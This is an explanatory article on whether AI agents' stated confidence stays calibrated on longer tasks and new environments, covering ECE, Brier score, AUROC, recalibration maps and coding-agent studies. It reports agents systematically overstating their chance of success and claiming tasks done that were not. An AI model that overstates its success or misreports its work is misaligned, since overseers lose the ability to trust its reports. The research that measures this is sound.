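# Whether AI agents' confidence stays calibrated on longer tasks and in unfamiliar environments

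## What calibration is and when it can be lost

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The idea started in meteorology, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. It also applies to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps, calling a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reading the result and choosing the next action. The agent, or a separate program that monitors it, can estimate the probability that the task will come out right. People who deploy agents would like to act on that estimate, for instance by accepting work rated above 90% and sending the rest to a person. This only makes sense if about 90% of the tasks given a 90% probability come out right, and if that remains true when the tasks get longer, the tools change, or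 the agent moves to an environment where nobody has checked its estimates.

### Runs, success and confidence

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It begins with the instruction, ends when the agent stops or reaches a step limit, and leaves a record of every action and tool result. Papers often call this record a trajectory.

Success depends on the state of the world at the end of the run, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. For code, success usually means passing a set of tests. For open-ended work, the judge is often a person or a second language model with a list of criteria.

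These verdicts contain mistakes, which distort measured calibration. An agent that completes a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if it is marked wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on a simulated customer-service benchmark in which an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The agents' measured calibration was clearly better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

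An agent's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities, its own statements or its internal activations. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one), and a monitor can average these over the last step or the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use both averages as baselines. The simplest method is to ask the model for its verbalized confidence, a probability of success stated in words or digits, either at the end or along the way. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 beside every action to rate the whole run. The correctness of the current step would be a poor target, because several different next steps may all lead to a solution. Probes are small classifiers that predict success from the model's internal activations, the values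 the network computes while it works. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, average the activations at the points where the agent commits to an action and fit a logistic regression on the result.

Whatever the source of the number, the condition for perfect calibration is the same:

P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c.

If an agent is calibrated, 80% of the runs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 should succeed. A probability of success has to be a probability over some collection of tasks, which this definition leaves unstated. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that calibration is a property of the predictor and the distribution together, so the same predictor can be calibrated on one distribution but not on another.

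An agent can lose calibration when its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent itself does not. Suppose a coding agent states 70% confidence on every task. Half its tasks are routine repairs, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half are large rewrites, where it succeeds 50% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated over this mix because it succeeds on 70% of tasks overall. If it is then given only rewrites, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

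### Measuring calibration and discrimination on ten runs

Ten invented runs are enough to show how the usual measures work. The agent states one of three confidence values each time.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The mean confidence is 0.72 and the success rate is 0.50. The difference, 0.22, is the agent's overconfidence.

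Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the gap group by group. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, one sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence and takes a weighted average:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − mean confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b. For the ten runs that is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22. It equals the overconfidence here only because every gap points the same way. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, but it can be a good deal larger, when an agent is too sure in some places and too timid in others.

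ECE depends on how runs are grouped. If ten runs at 0.9 confidence, of which seven succeed, are pooled with ten runs at 0.6, of which eight succeed, the group has a mean confidence of 0.75 and a success rate of 0.75, so its error is zero. ECE is also noisy in small samples. An agent with a true 90% chance of success will fail at least one of four runs about a third of the time, so the top row of the table is little evidence of overconfidence. Studies need hundreds of runs to reduce this noise, and agent runs are expensive.

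The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, calculated without groups. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and a lower score is better. At a stated probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. The squared differences for the ten runs add up to 2.32, which gives a score of 0.232. Forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 0.7, where a forecaster who says 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 0.9 or 0.5 expects 0.25.

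AUROC measures discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on the runs that succeed. The previous two measures don't isolate this. AUROC is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Each of the three successes at 0.9 has higher confidence than four failures and ties with one, for 4.5 points. Each of the two successes at 0.7 has higher confidence than two failures, ties with two and is lower than one, for 3 points. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so AUROC is 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

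We can compare the agent and two other predictors. One ignores the runs and always predicts the base rate, the share of runs that succeed, which is 0.5. The other keeps the agent's three groups but replaces each stated value with the group's actual success rate.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own numbers | 0.22 | 0.232 | 0.78 |
| The base rate on every run | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
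| Each group's success rate | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

The base-rate predictor has a perfect ECE, but it is useless because it cannot tell one run from another. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell runs apart. The base-rate predictor's Brier score is 0.250, where lower is better. Subtracting 0.075 for how well the agent separates good runs from bad ones, and adding 0.057 for its miscalibration, gives the agent's score of 0.232.

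An agent's confidence can have a very low calibration error and still barely separate successes from failures. Mammen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder, a small open-weight coding model, on Python tasks, and it solved 35.6% of them. A recalibrated average of its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, close to chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 that would have come from stating 35.6% on every run. On the same runs, the activation probe had a higher ECE, 0.040, but a better AUROC, 0.784, and a better Brier score, 0.179. Choosing by ECE alone would have favored the token probabilities, the less informative signal.

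How much each property matters depends on how people use the confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary engineering team whose review agent flags bugs in proposed code changes. The team automatically blocks a change whenever the agent is more than 85% confident, then discovers that flags at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time. A fixed threshold like this needs calibrated scores. If the team instead acts on the most confident half of the flags and has people check the rest, it needs only the ranking, however inaccurate the percentages are. Neither policy benefits from scores that have been adjusted to be right on average if the agent gives every flag about 70%.

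### Recalibration maps

If an agent's confidence scores rank its runs well by likelihood of success but are miscalibrated, a recalibration map can correct them without changing the agent. The map is a function, fitted on runs with known outcomes, that converts raw confidence into a corrected probability. Common maps adjust the log-odds of the raw confidence s, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and convert the result back to a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

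Temperature scaling has a single parameter T, greater than zero:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T).

Platt scaling has two, a slope a and a constant b:

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b).

A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. In the ten runs, a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or 3 to 1, which matches the top group's success rate. The same temperature lowers 0.7 only to 0.60, which is still too high, and raises 0.4 to 0.45, which is worse because both runs at 0.4 failed. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, whether it starts above or below. Platt scaling can also shift all the confidences down, because its constant b multiplies the odds by e^b. With a = 0.81 and b = −0.69, that factor is about a half, and the three confidences become 0.75, 0.50 and 0.27.

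Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula and fits whichever rising step function best matches the outcomes. Roitman's rule of thumb is that it needs more than a thousand labelled examples. Few people have that many labelled agent runs for one environment, which is a reason to expect that they will mostly use one- and two-parameter maps for agents.

None of this improves discrimination. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states as a proposition that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged on any distribution. If a success had higher confidence than a failure before the map, it still does afterward. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of a pair, but its flat steps turn some ordered pairs into ties. So if an agent's AUROC holds up in a new environment,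 that is no evidence that its probabilities are still calibrated.

Fitting a map means choosing the parameters that minimize the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), over a set of labelled runs. The map must be tested on different runs. The last row of the second table breaks this rule and gets a perfect ECE because its three numbers come from the same ten runs used to test it.

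Using separate runs for fitting and testing is not enough to show that a calibrator works in a new environment. Guo and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, which a random split of one benchmark guarantees. Mammen and colleagues use such splits, fitting on four fifths of the tasks and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Their results therefore show that a calibrator carries over to new tasks from the same benchmark, but not whether it carries over to another benchmark. Testing that requires leaving a whole environment out of the fitting and using it only for the test. The environment used for fitting is then the source, and the one left out is the target. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), image classifiers recalibrated on held-out pictures of familiar subtypes were still clearly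 worse calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

### What can change between source and target

A calibrator can fail in the target environment for different reasons, which statisticians classify by what stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) follows a standard classification into covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift, and a remaining category in which everything changes.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the odds of success for each input do not. For example, the coding agent that suddenly received only large rewrites had a 50% chance of success on any given rewrite both before and after the change, but it stated 70% because it did not distinguish rewrites from repairs. If it had stated 90% on repairs and 50% on rewrites, it would have stayed calibrated. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers in general: one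 that had learned the true odds for each input would be calibrated on both the source and target data. The loss of calibration therefore depends on how far an agent's confidence fails to distinguish tasks with different odds. Task length can cause miscalibration in this way. If long tasks fail more often and the agent's confidence ignores length, an agent calibrated on a mixture of short and long tasks will be overconfident when most of its tasks are long.

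In a prior shift, also called label shift, the base rate changes but the signals that successes and failures produce stay the same. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, illustrates this with a lung X-ray classifier when a pandemic changes how common a virus is. For an agent example, suppose a flight-booking agent shows high confidence on 80% of the runs that succeed and 20% of those that fail. In the quiet season, half of its runs succeed. Out of 100 runs, 40 successes and 10 failures then carry high confidence, so a high-confidence run succeeds 80% of the time. In the holiday season, failures have the same causes and look the same, but only 20 runs in 100 succeed. High confidence now covers 16 successes and 16 failures, so a high-confidence run succeeds 50% of the time.

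The agent still distinguishes good runs from bad as well as it did before. Its AUROC is the same in both seasons because AUROC compares successes with failures and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. A better predictor would also have become miscalibrated. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible predictor for the source needs a correction on the target, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule if the new base rate is known.

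Conditional shift, which *Shift Happens* lists as concept shift, is a change in what a given signal means. Suppose an agent files records through a tool that used to return an error whenever a write failed, but after an update the tool always returns "ok". The agent's runs look as clean as before and its confidence stays the same, but a clean run no longer shows that the record exists. Reweighting the source tasks to resemble the new ones does not help, because the tasks are the same. Adjusting for the base rate does not help much either, because many failures now look like successes. The agent can lose discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, as well as calibration.

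This last kind of change is the hardest to notice from outside. Afrin and Shihab prove that a method with labelled source data but only unlabelled target data cannot guarantee calibration in the target without some assumption about how signals relate to success there. One can construct two targets that look identical until someone checks the outcomes, such that any method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them. The person running the record-filing agent likewise can't tell which case she is in until she checks the database for the records.

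A real change in task or environment usually involves more than one kind of shift. A longer task probably lowers the base rate of success, and it can also change how strongly the same evidence predicts success. Ten error-free steps at the start are strong evidence of success in a twelve-step task, but much weaker evidence in a hundred-step task.

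## Image and text classifiers on shifted data

Researchers first used classifiers to measure how calibration holds up when the data change. A classifier reads one input and chooses one label from a fixed list. It scores every label and converts the scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses, and it succeeds if that label is right. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant before the conversion. The same label still scores highest, so accuracy does not change.

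### One temperature on familiar data

Guo and colleagues trained networks on six image collections and four text collections, setting aside part of each to fit the temperature, from 872 movie-review sentences to 25,000 photographs. Uncorrected ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 0.165 for a 110-layer network and 0.049 for a five-layer network of an older design. Their explanation is that a large network soon labels nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

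A single temperature reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013. It reduced the error of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, from 0.055 to 0.019. More flexible maps generally did no better. One that gave each class its own scale learned nearly the same scale for every class. Another, with a weight for every pair of classes, overfitted the 5,000 fitting photographs and raised the CIFAR-100 error to 0.255. So the networks were overconfident by a nearly uniform amount, which one number could correct. The gains on text were smaller. A news article classifier's error fell from 0.080 to 0.041, and another text classifier that started below 0.01 did not improve.

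### Distorted photographs and scrambled records

In all these tests, the examples came from the same collection as the ones used for fitting. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted a temperature on clean photographs and then distorted the test photographs. They made 80 distorted copies of each test set, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The distortions didn't change what the photographs showed, so the original labels remained valid. They also used 37 million records of online ads, where the model predicts whether a user clicks, and replaced categories in the records with random ones at increasing rates.

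The table gives the ECE they found at three percentiles over the shifted copies. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately.

| Data | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Temperature | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
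| ImageNet | No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | No correction | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| | Temperature | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on distorted photographs, but it helped less as the distortion grew. On ImageNet, it removed nearly half of the calibration error at the 25th percentile and about a fifth at the 75th. Guo and colleagues had used it to bring the error of all five of their CIFAR-10 networks below 0.01 on clean photographs, but a quarter of the distorted copies still had an error of 0.180 or more after scaling. On ad clicks, temperature scaling increased the error at every percentile, so a correction that works on familiar data can make calibration worse on shifted data.

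The ensemble stayed much better calibrated on photographs, probably because separately trained networks agree on familiar images but disagree on strange ones, and this disagreement lowers their average confidence on the strange images without a fitted correction. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. On ad clicks, the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single uncorrected network's, but its Brier score was better.

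Results on real changes of data were also mixed. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) tested a temperature fitted on ImageNet on black-and-white sketches of the same classes, and ECE fell only from 0.223 to 0.161. They also used Office-Home, which shows the same 65 classes of object as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Across all 12 combinations of fitting on one style and testing on another, average ECE went from 0.140 to 0.139. Temperatures fitted on clip art improved calibration on all the other styles, but those fitted on art or product pictures worsened it on all the others.

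### Why a mixed collection is not enough

Fitting one temperature on a varied collection, so that new data resemble something in it, can still leave a model poorly calibrated on individual domains. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* on 76 domains, which were the clean ImageNet test photographs and 75 distorted copies. The fitted temperature gave good calibration on the pooled data but much worse calibration on single domains, because it was too high for some and too low for others, and these errors cancelled in the pool. For one network, the average ECE on the domains used for fitting was 0.070 with the pooled temperature and 0.069 with no correction.

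Their own method predicts a temperature for each input. They first fit a separate temperature on labelled examples from each domain. They then take the feature vector that the network computes for each example in its next-to-last layer, and run a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from those features. A new image x gets the temperature

T(x) = θ · Ψ(x),

where Ψ(x) is its feature vector and θ holds the regression coefficients. The method needs no labels from the new domain and no indication of which domain the image belongs to.

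On domains left out of the fitting, the average ECE was as follows.

| Data | Network | No correction | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Microscope images of cells | ResNeXt-50 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| Photographs of landmarks | ResNet-50 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The ImageNet test was fairly easy because the regression was fitted on the clean photographs and the weakest and strongest distortions, so every unseen domain had an intensity between those extremes. The microscope test was harder, since the regression was fitted on four experiments and tested on 14 others, and it showed the largest gain. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound grows with the error on the known domains and with the distance between the new domain and the nearest mixture of known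 ones, so it gives no useful guarantee for a domain unlike any of them.

### Harder data need a different map

The temperatures differ between domains partly because some domains are harder. If a model is 90% confident on every input, it needs a temperature of about 1.6 when it is right 80% of the time and about 5.4 when it is right 60% of the time. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) base *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* on this dependence. Wrong answers add much more to the log loss than right ones, so the fitted parameters depend on the ratio of wrong to right answers in the fitting set. They selected ImageNet images to make fitting sets with different ratios and tested each resulting map on ordinary ImageNet images. Calibration was good when the fitting set was about as hard as the test set and got worse as the difference in difficulty grew. Shifted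 data are usually harder than source data, so a map fitted on source data usually corrects the model's confidence too little.

Their remedy blends the outputs of two calibrators. The easy one is fitted on the ordinary fitting set. The hard one is fitted on a version of that set that keeps all the wrong answers and randomly drops right ones until only one answer in eleven is right. The weight on the easy calibrator is the model's mean confidence on the new data divided by its mean confidence on the fitting data. With temperature scaling on a 152-layer network, blending lowered ECE from 0.158 to 0.104 on sketches and from 0.105 to 0.067 on artistic renditions. On photographs that other researchers had picked because they fool classifiers, ECE fell only from 0.426 to 0.381.

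That last result shows a weakness of the scheme, which estimates how hard the new data are from the model's own confidence, and that confidence stays too high on data chosen to cause errors. Salvador and colleagues had also relied on the model's confidence. They pixelated their fitting images at five intensities, fitted a temperature for each version, and applied the one whose mean confidence was closest to that of the unlabelled test images. This lowered the calibration error on sketches from 0.161 to 0.107, but on Office-Home it was slightly worse than no correction, at 0.143 against 0.140. The limit that Afrin and Shihab proved for unlabelled target data applies to both methods, which work to the extent that confidence falls when accuracy does.

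### Two failures from November 2026

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on about 191,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. They fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied it to about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. Because the networks were underconfident on the 202 images, all four temperatures fell between 0.75 and 0.82, and temperatures below 1 raise confidence. On MIMIC-CXR, the average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for instance from 0.721 to 0.764.

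That rise was inevitable because a temperature below 1 moves every confidence away from 0.5, whether the prediction is right or wrong. It would have happened on CheXpert as well. The lack of benefit is more informative. ECE changed by at most 0.006 in either direction, and the Brier score improved in none of the four cases. For one network's predictions of collapsed lung, the uncorrected ECE was 0.080 on CheXpert but only 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR, so the temperature was correcting an error that had mostly disappeared. The researchers attribute the drop to the condition's higher rate in MIMIC-CXR (5.9% against 3.5%), which offset the underconfidence. The temperature was also fitted on only 202 images, of which about seven would show a collapsed lung at a rate of 3.5%.

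Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, had no shift at all between fitting and test data, and one temperature still did damage. They studied Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability, on 1,065 synthetic questions that a language model had written and labelled. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable. But on the 270 questions with 11 or more options its mean confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy 72.2%, while on the 681 questions with three to five options its mean confidence was 0.633 and its accuracy 68.7%. The first group needed a temperature of 4.20 and the second 0.75. (The figure of 4.20 depends on how one treats probabilities that the log had rounded to zero, and other choices give about 2.3 to 2.8.)

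Fitting a single temperature to all the questions gave a value of 2.43 and raised pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. It lowered the confidence of every answer to limit the damage from the first group's confident mistakes, which made the model far more underconfident on the second group than before. With a temperature for each question type, pooled ECE fell to 0.039. With one confidence threshold for all questions and a target of at most 10% errors, the model could answer 6.9% of the questions using its original confidences and 46.3% using those corrected by type, with 10.5% errors in the latter case. Separate thresholds for each type did almost as well without any temperature, so most of the benefit came from treating the types separately.

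Even these separate temperatures helped less on question sets they had not been fitted on. Khan and Misri also fitted them on six of the seven question sets and tested on the seventh, in rotation. The average ECE over question types, which had fallen from 0.143 to 0.073 with random splits, fell only to 0.099, and calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model. Temperatures for each type improved calibration in 31 versions with random splits and in 21 with a whole set held out.

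### From classifiers to agents

Agent benchmarks have the same problem with mixtures. A benchmark that combines short and long tasks, or several environments, can have a low pooled ECE while every part of it is miscalibrated, and a single temperature may then worsen calibration. Khan and Misri could sort their questions by number of options because that number is visible before the model answers. The number of steps an agent will take is not known when it starts, so fitting a separate calibration map for long runs requires sorting tasks by something else, such as the time a skilled person would need.

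Agent researchers have far fewer labelled examples than the 25,000 images that Zou and colleagues used for their easy calibrator. They may still be able to fit a one-parameter map, since Khan and Misri's temperatures came close to their best with ten labelled questions of each type. But for the type with only 25 questions, plausible temperatures ranged from 0.20 to 0.88. Predicting temperatures for unseen domains takes more labels, because each domain in the regression needs enough to fit its own temperature. Yu and colleagues dropped landmark domains with fewer than 300 examples.

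An agent run also yields little evidence for the work it takes. An agent that states its confidence at each of 60 steps produces 60 numbers but only one outcome, so they count as about one example when fitting a calibration map. Agent research also has no equivalent of blurring a photograph, which gave Ovadia and colleagues 80 shifted test sets without any new labelling. When a tool or website changes, someone has to run the agent again and check whether it succeeded. An ensemble of agents would multiply that work by the number of members.

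Classifiers and agents differ most in how their confidence is produced. A classifier's confidence is always the same function of the input, however unusual the input, while an agent's confidence depends on everything in the run so far, including the text that the environment returns through tool results. A new environment can therefore change how often an agent is right when it states 80% confidence, and a calibration map fitted earlier can't account for that change. Methods that infer difficulty from a fall in mean confidence can also fail, because an agent's confidence may not fall as its tasks get harder. They would detect no increase in difficulty for the coding agent that always states 70%.

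## Coding agents asked for their odds during the work

An agent collects evidence as it works, such as error messages and test results, so its estimate of success could become more accurate over time. Two studies checked this on coding tasks by asking language models for their probability of success at several points in a run. Both found overconfidence in almost all cases, but in one study the confidence of several models rose during the run, and in the other it fell.

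### Predictions before a short task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that a model can answer by writing a single function. They showed each model a problem and asked how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, to solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake. They then had the model write the function in a separate conversation and tested the code. They used models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, all with hidden reasoning off, because a model that reasons before it answers could solve the problem first and then rate a finished solution.

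Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so their confidence estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, though AUROC seemed to improve with capability among the Claude models.

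Barkan and colleagues also tested whether failing makes the models' estimates more accurate. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for wrong code. The problems came from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, mixed so that a model could solve half of the contracts across 512 sequences. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, but every model's mean estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

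Some models nevertheless made better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose, although its stated probabilities fell only a little and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing. For each model, a threshold on the stated probability predicted most of its decisions to accept or decline, which is some evidence that the stated probabilities are connected to what the models do.

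### Odds after every tool call

To test longer work, Barkan and colleagues ran an agent on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in a real code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, a limit it rarely reached. After every call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the rest. When it submitted its work, they asked whether its edits had resolved the issue. They told the agent at the start that its job was to give accurate estimates, and that these mattered more than solving the task.

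They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning. The Claude models included Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, each with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens.

All ten were overconfident throughout. Barkan and colleagues plot the step-by-step values as curves, which went in these directions:

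| Models | Overconfidence during the run | AUROC during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | Rose early, then fell below its starting value |
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Rose |
| GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning | No substantial fall | Rose |
| GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning | No substantial fall | Did not rise steadily |

Each curve covers the same tasks with the same final outcomes at every step, so the true success rate is constant. Any rise in the mean estimate is therefore an equal rise in overconfidence. When an agent submitted before its 70th call, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward. The later parts of the curves include many finished runs with fixed estimates, so any late change comes from runs still in progress.

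The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and then fell because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, where it kept rising. For example, an agent might start two tasks at 60% confidence and by call 10 be at 90% on the one it will solve and 65% on the one it will fail, which ranks them correctly. If its confidence on the second task reaches 95% by call 40 while the first stays at 90%, the ranking is wrong. The early estimates would therefore have been more useful than the late ones for deciding which Sonnet runs to abandon.

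Some of the Sonnet models ranked their runs significantly better when asked the last question, after they had submitted and reflected on their work. Of all ten models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call.

The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better, because training in reasoning might encourage a model to notice and correct its mistakes. General ability didn't predict which models did better either. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one that became much less overconfident.

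### A separate reviewer on harder tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt a task and a separate instance of the same model estimate the first agent's chance of success. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The estimating agent could read files, search the code and look at the version history, but it could not run or change anything.

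The study used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the required change averaged 107 lines across about four files. The GPT agent solved 35% of the tasks, the Gemini agent 22% and the Claude agent 27%. Reviewers who saw the task description and the finished patch predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, respectively.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, when the reviewer could read the run so far.

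| Model (success rate) | Point in run | Mean estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 25% | 0.67 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | 50% | 0.63 | +0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 0.47 | +0.12 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 25% | 0.87 | +0.65 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 0.80 | +0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 25% | 0.58 | +0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
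| | 50% | 0.37 | +0.10 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Confidence fell in all three models, and calibration error mostly fell with it, but the GPT and Claude reviewers got no better at recognizing failing runs. GPT's ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 because its estimates moved down towards a low success rate, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, close to chance. Claude's estimates fell below the success rate, leaving it underconfident by 10 points, and its AUROC got worse.

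Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and the averages for successes and failures stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's drop was slightly larger on runs that succeeded (0.46) than on runs that failed (0.38), so a rule that stopped runs when confidence fell sharply would have done slightly worse than stopping runs at random. Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, so that figure is very uncertain.

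Confidence was higher once the work was finished. Claude's mean estimate was 17% at the three-quarter point, but reviewers shown the finished patch gave an average of 61%. GPT's rose from 47% to 73%. A finished patch usually looks like reasonable code and doesn't show the false starts and errors in a partial run.

Reviewers shown no solution ranked the tasks slightly better than reviewers shown the patch. Their AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, though all favor the reviewers shown no solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task required adding support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing a patch, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success because the agent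 would have to know an exact internal name. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed.

### Asking for bugs

The standard prompt asked the reviewer to assess whether the patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told it to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability. Here are the results for all three models, and for reviewers who estimated before any work began.

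| Model | Reviewer | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | +0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After, standard prompt | +0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug-finding prompt | +0.26 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | +0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After, standard prompt | +0.55 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug-finding prompt | +0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
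| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | +0.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After, standard prompt | +0.34 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug-finding prompt | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

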